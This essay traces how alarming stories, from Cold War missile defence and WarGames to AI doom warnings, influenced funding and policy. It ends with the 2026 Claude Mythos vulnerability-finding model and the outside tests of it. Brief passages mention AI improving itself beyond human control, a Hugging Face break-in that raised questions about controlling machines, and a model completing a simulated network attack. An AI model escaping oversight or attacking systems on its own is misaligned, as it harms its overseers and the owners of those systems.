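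Missile defence was a small part of what the Council wanted. Gluckman (1981) told L5 members in *Space, The Crucial Frontier* that the Council had asked for a base in low Earth orbit, the capability to build a permanent lunar base by 2000, and $30 million a year to study solar power stations in space. Its members warned that neglecting space meant "betting national survival" to save a tiny part of the budget. They suggested that beam weapons in orbit might one day provide reliable missile defences. Reagan's budget proposals that spring cut about $600 million from NASA and left no room for new projects.

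#### The claims and the doubts

Pournelle said the Council's first report reached the office of William Clark, a Reagan adviser, within hours. The L5 Society named a different adviser, Richard Allen, and said the president had a copy on his desk. Pournelle also had friendly letters from Reagan, from the White House science adviser, George Keyworth, and from the deputy national security adviser, Robert McFarlane. Heinlein went further and credited the speech to "endless effort by a mere handful of us" in a 1985 letter, which McCray quotes in *The Right(wing) Stuff*.

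Victor Reis, who handled space policy for Keyworth, believed the reports never reached Reagan and had little effect. McCray, a historian of technology, also rejects Heinlein's claim, because nobody has found evidence linking his advocacy to the speech, though he allows that White House staff may have been embarrassed to admit taking advice from novelists. Westwick finds "no contemporary evidence" that the Council played a direct part. He attributes SDI to advances in electronics, radar and infrared sensors, arguments over how to protect American missiles from a Soviet attack, and moral pressure from Catholic bishops and the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals.

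Pournelle's letters from officials show only that they were polite to him. McFarlane's is the most interesting because he drafted the missile-defence passage of the speech, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012). But Michaud gives no date for the letter, and McFarlane may have been thanking Pournelle for another report, which the Council issued in August 1983, five months after the speech.

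Reagan had also been interested in missile defence for years. As governor of California, he visited the Livermore weapons laboratory for a briefing on it at the invitation of the physicist Edward Teller. In his 1976 presidential campaign, he attacked the policy of preventing nuclear war by threatening retaliation. Westwick (2008) points out in *Remembering Reagan and SDI* that by 1980 Reagan had heard about new kinds of missile defence from various people. Teller, the most famous of them, did not get personal access to him as president until September 1982, so an informal group of novelists and engineers probably did not reach him more easily.

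The space enthusiasts have a better claim to indirect influence. Daniel Graham, a retired general, presented Reagan's White House with a plan for 432 armed satellites, and his organisation, High Frontier, made two presentations to the president himself. Graham had recruited some of his staff from the L5 Society. Westwick credits the society with helping to prepare the public for defences in space, and its members may also have helped to supply the language. In 1978 one member, J. Peter Vajk, wrote that lasers in space would make long-range missiles "totally obsolete".

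The novelists' claim to the speech has a rival. LaRouche PAC's *Remembering LaRouche's Role in the SDI* credits the speech to years of work by Lyndon LaRouche, a fringe politician who ran repeatedly for president. His followers are as certain as Heinlein was, so certainty doesn't help us judge which claim is right.

The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI but never built the shield. Nobody built the settlements either, although Westwick believes the programme gave some momentum to reusable rockets and infrared astronomy. The idea of the shield still affected diplomacy. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, nearly agreed to eliminate all their strategic ballistic missiles, but the deal failed because Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory.

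### A film, a novel and two presidents

Nobody can show that Reagan read the Council's report, but he did watch *WarGames*, a film released in June 1983 in which a teenager searching for computer games accidentally dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan saw the film at Camp David on its opening weekend. A few days later he described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

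The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about the security of shared computers since 1967. Specialists had known of the weakness for about sixteen years before Reagan asked about it. Kaplan makes a good case that the film got the question to the top of government sooner, after experts had failed to get it there.

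It is harder to show that the directive depended on the film. In the summer of 1983 the press reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee, known as the 414s, had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Those break-ins would have been a good reason for a review even if Reagan had never seen the film.

Lasker and Parkes had a hit, but the policy had little to do with their film's moral, that nobody can win a nuclear war. The directive gave the National Security Agency, America's electronic eavesdropping service, a leading role in protecting government computers, including civilian ones. The agency gained power from a story it had no part in telling. Many members of Congress objected, and a 1987 law moved responsibility for most civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards.

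In early 1998, fifteen years after *WarGames*, President Bill Clinton read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), in which a terrorist attacks New York with a genetically engineered virus. He asked officials and scientists how plausible such an attack was. That June he asked Congress for an extra $294 million to prepare for biological and chemical attacks, and in January 1999 he proposed spending $1.4 billion on such defences in the next budget.

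*Germs* (2001), a history of biological weapons by Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, describes Clinton's interest in the novel along with many other reasons for his concern. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and Iraq had admitted to making biological weapons. Defectors had revealed the huge scale of the Soviet germ-weapons programme. In 1996, a year before Preston's book came out, Congress had passed a law to train American cities to cope with such attacks.

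Preston profited from his book as any successful novelist does, and he testified to the Senate about the biological threat. Unlike Le Queux, he had spent years reporting on the science, and he was open about writing fiction. His book probably made the danger more vivid to a president whose staff were already working on it. No one has shown how much of the funding depended on the book. A fair test would compare the plans officials had before Clinton read the novel with the budget he sent to Congress afterwards.

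### The atomic scientists' campaign

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had far more authority than any novelist. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many of them campaigned to put atomic energy under international control. They warned that there was no defence against the bomb, that America could not keep it secret, and that other countries would have their own within a few years. By the end of the year they had formed a national federation and launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

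The atomic scientists used fear openly. In January 1946 Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, told readers of *Collier's* magazine that he was frightened and was writing to frighten them too. In the bestselling collection *One World or None* (1946), a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima described the same kind of bomb exploding over Manhattan.

At home the scientists won a good deal. They helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic research. In August 1946 Congress put that research under a civilian commission instead, though with strict secrecy rules. Here the scientists had a specific bill to oppose and senators who needed their expertise.

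They did not achieve their main aim, international control of atomic energy. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for it to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage dangerous atomic activities, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. By the end of 1947 the talks had stalled, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

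Paul Boyer, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), argues that the atomic scientists had aroused a fear that other people could use to promote different policies. A citizen terrified of atomic war might support world government, but might just as easily want more American bombs, air-raid shelters and a harder line against Moscow. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin*, later wrote that in trying to scare people into being rational, scientists had scared many of them into hatred.

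David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, before the scientists' campaign had properly begun. Nothing they told the American public could have stopped him, so their failure doesn't prove that frightening people is useless. It does show that a well-founded warning can fail, whereas Le Queux's stories of mostly imaginary spies helped to create the Secret Service Bureau, an organisation that still exists. Officials could set up the bureau on their own for very little money, while international control needed the consent of a hostile government.

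Physicists as a profession prospered in the years that followed. Much of their money came from governments competing in the arms race that Urey and his colleagues had tried to prevent.

### The panic of 1938

The most famous example of a frightening story's power is Orson Welles's radio adaptation of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on CBS on 30 October 1938. Much of the first half took the form of news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The next day, newspapers across the United States reported that the programme had caused mass panic. Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, gave these reports academic support in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), which estimated that six million people had heard the broadcast and that more than a million of them had been frightened.

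Later researchers have found a much smaller panic. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow reviewed the evidence in *Slate* in 2013. A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households on the evening of the broadcast, and only about 2 percent of those it reached were listening to Welles. None of them described the programme as news. Cantril had relied partly on a survey taken six weeks later, after people had read a great deal about the panic, and some may have remembered more fear than they had felt.

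In *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), A. Brad Schwartz examined some 2,000 letters that listeners sent to Welles and to the federal regulator. He reports that some people were truly terrified but very few ran from their homes. Many letter-writers were more worried about how gullible other Americans had been, which they knew about only from the newspapers.

Pooley and Socolow think the newspapers exaggerated because radio was taking their advertising. A panic made radio look irresponsible, and several papers used it to argue that broadcasters could not be trusted with the news. Having this motive doesn't prove that the papers acted on it. News agencies had collected scattered reports of frightened listeners overnight, and an editor with no grudge against radio might also have put those reports on the front page.

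Like the newspapers, Welles and Cantril benefited from the tale. Welles became a national celebrity, and Campbell's Soup soon sponsored his programme, which had had no sponsor before. Cantril got a striking subject for a book.

People therefore need to check claims about a story's influence as carefully as the story itself. Le Queux had books to sell when he boasted of his part in founding the Secret Service Bureau. Heinlein was trying to win an argument when he told a critic of SDI that he had helped create it. Opponents of a story can also gain from exaggerating its influence. Newspapers may have done so in 1938, because a broadcast that seemed dangerous gave them a stronger case for restricting radio, their rival.

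## What did AI inherit from science fiction and earlier technology promises?

In the early 1980s, American AI researchers had their own invasion scare, in which Japan was going to take over the world economy with intelligent computers. It came when promises about AI no longer brought in money.

### The Japanese threat

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), such promises helped persuade the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, to fund AI generously for a decade. But no computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, and by the early 1970s the agency was cutting its support. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers felt they couldn't promise less in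 a new proposal than in the previous one, so they promised more.

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists such as doctors. In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers with human-like intelligence, based partly on ideas like his. In a speech at the launch in Tokyo, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration. Garvey reports that Feigenbaum then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

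He and the writer Pamela McCorduck turned the warning into a book, *The Fifth Generation* (1983). They argued that knowledge was replacing raw materials as the source of national wealth. Japan had few raw materials, so they thought it had to dominate the new knowledge industry and was using its computer project to do so. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* summarised their forecast that the country that introduced such machines would become pre-eminent economically and strategically. He and McCorduck warned that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". In fact the Japanese project was basic research, and its organisers had no plans for commercial products.

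*Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of the programme that followed, reports that many computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress believed him. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable, and suggested DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one of the agencies that could respond to Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior congressional aide, complained to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the government seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start a new computing programme, and Battista told him to spend substantially more.

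Cooper and Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, had both visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach. They used the Japanese threat anyway, and Cooper later admitted that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He also admitted that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material. Officials rarely leave such clear evidence of using an alarming story about AI that they did not believe. On 8 December 1983 President Reagan signed the law that funded the Strategic Computing Initiative.

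Kahn had wanted a larger budget since 1979, before Japan announced anything, and by 1982 he was proposing to spend up to $225 million a year, so Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book didn't create the plan. The defence budget was also growing quickly. Roland still judges that fear of Japan was the most effective argument for selling the programme to Congress. As with Le Queux and the Secret Service Bureau, a scare probably helped officials get something they already wanted.

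At a meeting of expert-systems pioneers recorded by the Computer History Museum (2020), Feigenbaum said that DARPA's managers had used the Japanese project as "an excuse for getting some more money". His account agrees with Cooper's, though it is convenient for him because it makes the agency responsible for the exaggeration.

#### What Feigenbaum gained, and what DARPA got

Before he began to warn about Japan, Feigenbaum had helped start two companies that sold expert systems, IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp) and Teknowledge. In late 1983 IntelliGenetics was running out of money, and Feigenbaum recommended that it apply to the new programme. DARPA gave it a $1.29 million contract in 1984 and gave Teknowledge an initial $1.8 million. With the later sums that Roland mentions, including a $5.4 million extension that a DARPA manager requested for Teknowledge, the total is about $11 million,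 which was a lot for two small firms but only about 1 percent of what DARPA spent.

These contracts show that he stood to gain from the scare, but they don't show that he was insincere. He had worked on expert systems for years before Japan's announcement, and someone who thought they were the future of computing would naturally invest in them and worry about losing the lead.

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing but never got the machine intelligence it had promised. Speech recognition beat its targets, but computer vision fell well short, and neither of Feigenbaum's companies built the general-purpose tool DARPA had ordered. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, told both firms to expect no further support for it, and the programme shifted towards faster computers. Brian McCune, who built expert systems for the military, remembered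 officials saying that one logistics application had saved enough to pay for 25 years of AI research. McCune was a contractor recalling someone else's estimate, but his account is a reason not to call the whole programme a waste.

Other governments also funded programmes, and Garvey counts $500 million for Britain's Alvey programme and $1.5 billion for a European one. The AI scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out in 1983 that Japan's supposedly frightening goals were ones American researchers had claimed to be close to reaching 25 years earlier. Few people with grants had a reason to dwell on that. One participant told a conference in 1985 that "Strategic Computing is already a success", adding, "We've got the money."

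### Grey goo

In nanotechnology, by contrast, the scientists who won the funding tried to get rid of the frightening story. K. Eric Drexler, who had sat with two founders of AI on the 1981 space council, imagined "assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These machines, the size of large molecules, would be able to build almost anything, including copies of themselves. They would bring abundance and cure disease.

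Self-copying machines could also run out of control. Drexler asked his readers to imagine one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours the number would have doubled 36 times, to more than 68 billion. With enough material, the machines would outweigh the Earth within two days. People called this danger "grey goo".

In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. A government brochure promised, in language much like Drexler's, to shape the world "atom by atom". That April Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew on Drexler's warning in a long article for *Wired* and suggested that humanity should give up some lines of research.

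Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and the initiative's leading scientific spokesman, replied in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He argued that a machine would need more "fingers" to place each atom than could fit in the space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that his machines would position reactive molecules without them, as enzymes do. Smalley ended their exchange in 2003 by accusing Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children".

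The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded, maintains that Smalley attacked the idea because Joy's fears threatened government funding. The institute was not a neutral judge of his motives, and Smalley may simply have believed the chemical objections he gave. Years into the initiative, The New Atlantis noted that the government had spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology but none on Drexler's kind. Reviewers who thought assemblers were unworkable would have made the same choice even if they weren't worried about public fear.

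Drexler came to regret the story. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues. He and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, now argued that factories on this scale would work better if they did not copy themselves.

This case counts against the idea that doom reliably sells a technology. Joy had told the public that nanotechnology was powerful enough to end the world, but the field's leading spokesman treated the claim as a nuisance. The initiative's backers already had attractive promises about medicine and materials, which were enough to win support.

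### Salvation as a fundraising pitch

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the fullest account of how promises of this kind might serve researchers. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) he studied popular books by Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others, who predicted that machines would surpass human beings and that people would copy their minds into computers and live for ever. Geraci saw in these books the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world ends and the saved enter a perfect one in new bodies. Some of the books included a last battle. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, expected a war that would kill billions, between people who wanted to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them. Geraci thought the books raised roboticists' standing and helped them attract money by making engineering look like work on humanity's salvation.

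The religious pattern is easy to confirm by reading the books, but Geraci's claim about money is harder to support. He spent time at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec worked, and found that the visions in these books played little part in most researchers' daily work. The history of Strategic Computing also counts against his claim, because the program was promoted through practical applications, with no mention of eternal life. Kahn wanted Congress to fund better technology in general, without specifying its uses. Cooper thought nobody would accept that, and made him add a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles.

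Geraci is more persuasive about prestige. Kurzweil helped to found Singularity University in 2008, with backing from Google and space at a NASA site, and in 2012 Google hired him as a director of engineering. But he was already a famous inventor, so his books can't fully explain this success. Properly testing Geraci's claim about money would require finding funders who said such a vision had motivated them. Some appeared in the year Geraci published, and many of them knew one another through science fiction and the groups that formed around it.

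### From Campbell's magazine to the rationalists

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the political scientist Henry Farrell joked that the dispute resembled a fight between rival factions of Dianetics, the mental therapy that became Scientology. He developed the joke into an argument in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology* (Farrell, 2023), which called the debate about AI safety an unintended consequence of genre fiction.

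Dianetics began in *Astounding Science Fiction*, the most influential magazine in the field, which John W. Campbell edited and L. Ron Hubbard regularly wrote for. In May 1950 Campbell published Hubbard's theory that the mind is a perfect computer that makes mistakes only because of "engrams", recordings of painful experiences. A patient who got rid of them would become a "clear", like a calculating machine with nothing left on its dials. Campbell believed the therapy had helped his sinuses and recommended it to his readers. He soon fell out with Hubbard, who later founded the Church of Scientology.

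Farrell traces the fear of AI to an old science fiction cliché in which people switch on the ultimate computer and ask it whether there is a God, and it answers that there is one now. Vernor Vinge developed the idea more seriously. He used "singularity", a physics term for the inside of a black hole, to mean the moment when machines become more intelligent than people and the future becomes impossible to predict. Kurzweil turned this into a hopeful prophecy, which the novelist Ken MacLeod called "the Rapture of the Nerds".

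The connection between Campbell and Vinge is closer than Farrell's article suggests. In 1966 Campbell published one of Vinge's first stories, about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists had raised by linking it to a computer. Vinge proposed another about the first human to receive the same treatment. He later recalled Campbell's reply: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell's point was that no author could convincingly portray a mind far superior to his own. Vinge's idea of the singularity extends this difficulty to history, since people could not foresee events shaped by such minds.

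Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took up Vinge's idea as a young man and came to fear it. In the 2000s he gathered an online following, the rationalists, who used probability theory to try to correct errors in human thinking. They also discussed how a superhuman machine would reason and whether anyone could control it.

#### A Harry Potter story as a recruiting text

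Yudkowsky's most popular work is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that is not about AI. He published it free online in instalments between 2010 and 2015, and it runs to about 660,000 words. In his version, a scientist has raised Harry, who arrives at the school of magic determined to experiment on magic. Many chapters teach a real idea from psychology or statistics. Near the end, Yudkowsky left Harry in a seemingly hopeless position and gave readers a few days to think of a way out, warning that the story would end badly if they failed.

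The story brought many people to LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, where they could read about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky's notes to readers also advertised training workshops. Others in the movement later used the book deliberately to recruit people. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds projects meant to protect humanity's future, awarded $28,000 to give printed copies to winners of mathematics competitions. None of this shows how many readers changed their minds about AI. Some of the teenagers who enjoyed the 660,000-word story were probably interested enough in scientific reasoning to have found the website anyway.

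#### How far the comparison goes

Hubbard and Yudkowsky are alike in how they found followers and donors. Both offered readers of science fiction a theory of why people think badly, a method for thinking better and a part in something enormously important.

Farrell concedes two large differences. Machine learning works, whereas the only use of the "E-meter", the electrical device that Scientologists use in counselling, is to take people's money. Scientology also earns more as its members' belief grows, because they buy more counselling, but someone who really fears AI has a reason not to sell it. Farrell thought this tension explained the crisis at OpenAI, where two of the directors who removed Altman had ties to the rationalists or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

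Bill Benzon, who had spent years reading LessWrong, added another difference in a comment under Farrell's article. Yudkowsky cannot discipline members the way Scientology's hierarchy can, and people on the site openly question his technical knowledge. The rationalists do have billionaire donors, as Benzon noted, but they also give away their central texts and argue with their founder, so they lack much of what makes Scientology notorious.

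The comparison is weakest when it extends from the rationalists to everyone else who worries about AI. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) wrote that rationalists and their philosophical allies founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky's ideas certainly reached its founders, but Altman was a start-up investor and Ilya Sutskever was a leading neural network researcher. Neither belonged to the rationalist movement the way Campbell belonged to Dianetics.

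#### Cautionary tales as plans

The novelist Charles Stross believes that technology billionaires grew up on science fiction meant as entertainment or warning and are now trying to build what they read about. He illustrates this with a well-known internet joke in which a novelist invents the "Torment Nexus" as a cautionary tale and a company proudly announces that it has created the Torment Nexus.

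The books they mention only partly support him. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, found that the author these men mention most is Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels describe a civilisation in which mostly benevolent machines look after everybody. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Dario Amodei refers to one of the novels in his essay on the benefits of AI, and Elon Musk named the company that manages his fortune after another.

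Banks was a socialist who detested the super-rich, so his admirers may well have missed much of his meaning. But he did not write the Culture as a cautionary tale like the Torment Nexus. Boucher and McAvan also warn against treating fiction as the cause of what the companies do. They see it as a ready-made language in which powerful people can describe and justify their plans. A list of favourite novels can't show whether fiction inspired those plans or only helped to justify them, because people who already want to build intelligent machines will tend to like books about them.

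#### Does it matter where an idea came from?

Farrell retold the story in *The Singularity is Nigh!* and mentioned Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and lack of formal training. One reader objected that neither had any bearing on whether Yudkowsky was right, and logically the reader was correct. An idea can appear in fiction and still be right. The physicist Leo Szilard read about atomic bombs in an H. G. Wells novel in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made them possible. The argument about AI doesn't depend on fiction anyway. Vinge's later novels about an intelligence explosion don't make Good's reasoning about it any better or worse.

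In his 2025 article, Farrell also concedes that these visions are not "inherently stupid" and that the early breakthroughs might never have happened without them. He compares the believers to the Calvinists in Max Weber's sociology, whose fear of damnation made them work and save, which accidentally helped create modern capitalism.

This history can affect how much weight to give to agreement among engineers. If a thousand of them each concluded from their own work that AI might kill everyone, that would be strong evidence. It would be weaker if most had picked up the idea from the same novels and websites as teenagers. Farrell's main complaint is that arguments over imaginary gods crowd out discussion of the systems people use now, which could be true even if the danger is real. He also wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether we could learn much about existing AI from such theories, but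 the break-in at Hugging Face has since made the control of machines a practical question.

### How warnings helped to found AI companies

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and soon devoted it to making superhuman AI safe. Its most important early donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. In 2010, Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting a London company called DeepMind, spoke at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. They wanted to meet Thiel, and Yudkowsky introduced them. Thiel's investment firm put £1.4 million into DeepMind, as Cade Metz describes in *Genius Makers* (2021).

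Legg took the warnings seriously, and in 2011 he told an interviewer from LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays, and he invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on it. Musk later gave the same reason for his own investment in the company.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which alarmed Musk. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he told Musk in an email that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. The email became public years later in a lawsuit.

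OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In the announcement, which Farrell quotes, the founders said it was hard to imagine how much AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". They promised to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of their own interests. This gave researchers who might have distrusted an ordinary company a reason to join.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman was in a position to know, at least about OpenAI, but he was also teasing a man who wanted to shut his company down, so "than anyone else" is probably somewhat exaggerated.

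The technology did not depend on these warnings. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto showed that neural networks could recognise objects in photographs far better than rival methods, and Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu were soon competing for researchers. Large firms would have spent heavily on AI even without the warnings, which had more effect on who entered the race and why. Without them DeepMind might have struggled to find its first investors, because most scientists thought its goal absurd, and OpenAI would have lacked its main public reason for existing. No one knows whether the warnings brought powerful AI forward by months or by years.

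Yudkowsky gained readers, donations and influence from his warnings, but got the opposite of what he asked for. In 2021 he wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for how badly the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". That year, former OpenAI employees who were worried about how the company was handling safety founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large round of investment.

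## Does warning of catastrophe help AI companies sell and raise money?

By 2026 the leading AI companies had products, customers and plans to sell shares to the public, and no longer depended on a few wealthy believers. Critics argued that warnings of catastrophe had become part of the sales effort.

### How a warning could sell

Lee Vinsel's 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, which introduced the term criti-hype, was mainly about academics and journalists. He complained that they accepted technology firms' claims that an invention would transform life, but predicted harm instead of benefit, and that neither they nor the boosters checked whether the invention worked.

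Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* describes a joke by the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray". Advertisers would pay for such a ray, so a critic who accuses Facebook of having one is repeating the company's own pitch. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI.

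Critics in 2026 go further, because the companies' own staff now give the warnings. Serazio argues that warning of a machine that could wipe out civilisation implies that it can also handle routine office work such as email. He adds that the most valuable companies in history can justify their share prices only if they are selling the most powerful technologies in history. Seymour makes the same point about funding in Jacobin. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan describes another advantage of the warnings. If superintelligence is inevitable and only its builders can make it safe, the public has a reason to back the builders who sound most worried. Quartz read Amodei's long January 2026 essay on AI's dangers partly as "a positioning statement" of this kind.

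Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not".

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings of catastrophe "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious car makers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same in "When AI builds itself", a report about AI that improves itself beyond human control. He argues that if the companies believe such warnings, they must stop work and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

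Newport's choice leaves out the companies' usual defence, that a firm which stops alone only gives the lead to a less careful one. The Ford comparison also weakens the claim that warning of doom helps sales. Ford would never publish such a report, because trucks that catch fire put customers off.

Serazio could answer that AI is different from a truck. A buyer can't judge how much a truck can carry from the fact that it catches fire, but the skill that lets an AI system break into a network is also useful for defending one. But customers want a machine that is both capable and obedient, and the warnings are about machines that disobey. Missile makers also advertise destructive power, but they promise that the missile will go where the buyer aims it.

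If the argument is right, a warning should raise a company's sales, investment or valuation more than an announcement of the same abilities without the warning. This comparison is needed because when a company calls its new model both powerful and dangerous, the claim that it is powerful may be what attracts all the new customers. Companies should also warn most when they are raising money.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

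In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it, but published only a much smaller version. It cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", meaning fake news, impersonation and spam, not extinction. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing the results.

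OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two computer science graduates of Brown University had built and published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version, which OpenAI had already released while holding the full model back.

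The warning made GPT-2 famous. Google had released BERT, another important language model, four months earlier without a similar warning, and few people outside the field noticed. But BERT analyses text, while GPT-2 could write an entertaining news story about talking unicorns, so journalists might have preferred to cover GPT-2 even without the warning.

The GPT-2 announcement is not a test of whether fear attracts customers, because OpenAI had nothing to sell until it opened a commercial service in June 2020. The timing of its fundraising looks more suspicious. In March 2019, a month after the announcement, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

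One of Microsoft's reasons for investing in OpenAI was fear of a competitor rather than of the technology. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, sent Satya Nadella and Bill Gates an email headed "Thoughts on OpenAI", in which he wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training AI models. The court in the US government's antitrust case against Google released the email in 2024 with long passages blacked out. We therefore can't rule out that OpenAI's warning also impressed him, but the gap with Google would have been reason enough to invest.

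### Claude Mythos and the charge of fear marketing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic limited access to about fifty organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay five times the price of its best public model.

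Later that month Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing" on a podcast. He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter. Altman's company, OpenAI, competes with Anthropic, and it soon restricted a cybersecurity model of its own to vetted users. Other critics suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer Mythos to everyone and cited the model's dangers because that explanation was more flattering.

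Several outsiders then tested the model or checked its results:

- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos solved 73 percent of its expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps, and it succeeded in three attempts out of ten. The institute pointed out that nobody was defending the simulated network.
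- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in it. An earlier Anthropic model had found 22. Mozilla added that a top human researcher could have found every one of them.
- AISLE, a security company with its own AI product to sell, gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight of the models it tried recognised one of the most prominent. This was a much easier task than searching a whole operating system without knowing where to look.
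- Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a tool that billions of devices use to transfer data, received a Mythos report listing five confirmed security flaws. His team judged that only one was real, and that it was minor. He concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing.

Stenberg's experience shows that Mythos was less impressive on code that other tools had already searched thoroughly, but the results from Mozilla and the institute still show a large advance over earlier models. Criti-hype is a poor description of Mythos, because the powers Anthropic claimed for it were mostly real. A true warning can still be good advertising. If the company with the best tool for finding security flaws warns a bank that its software has many of them, the bank has an obvious reason to become a customer.

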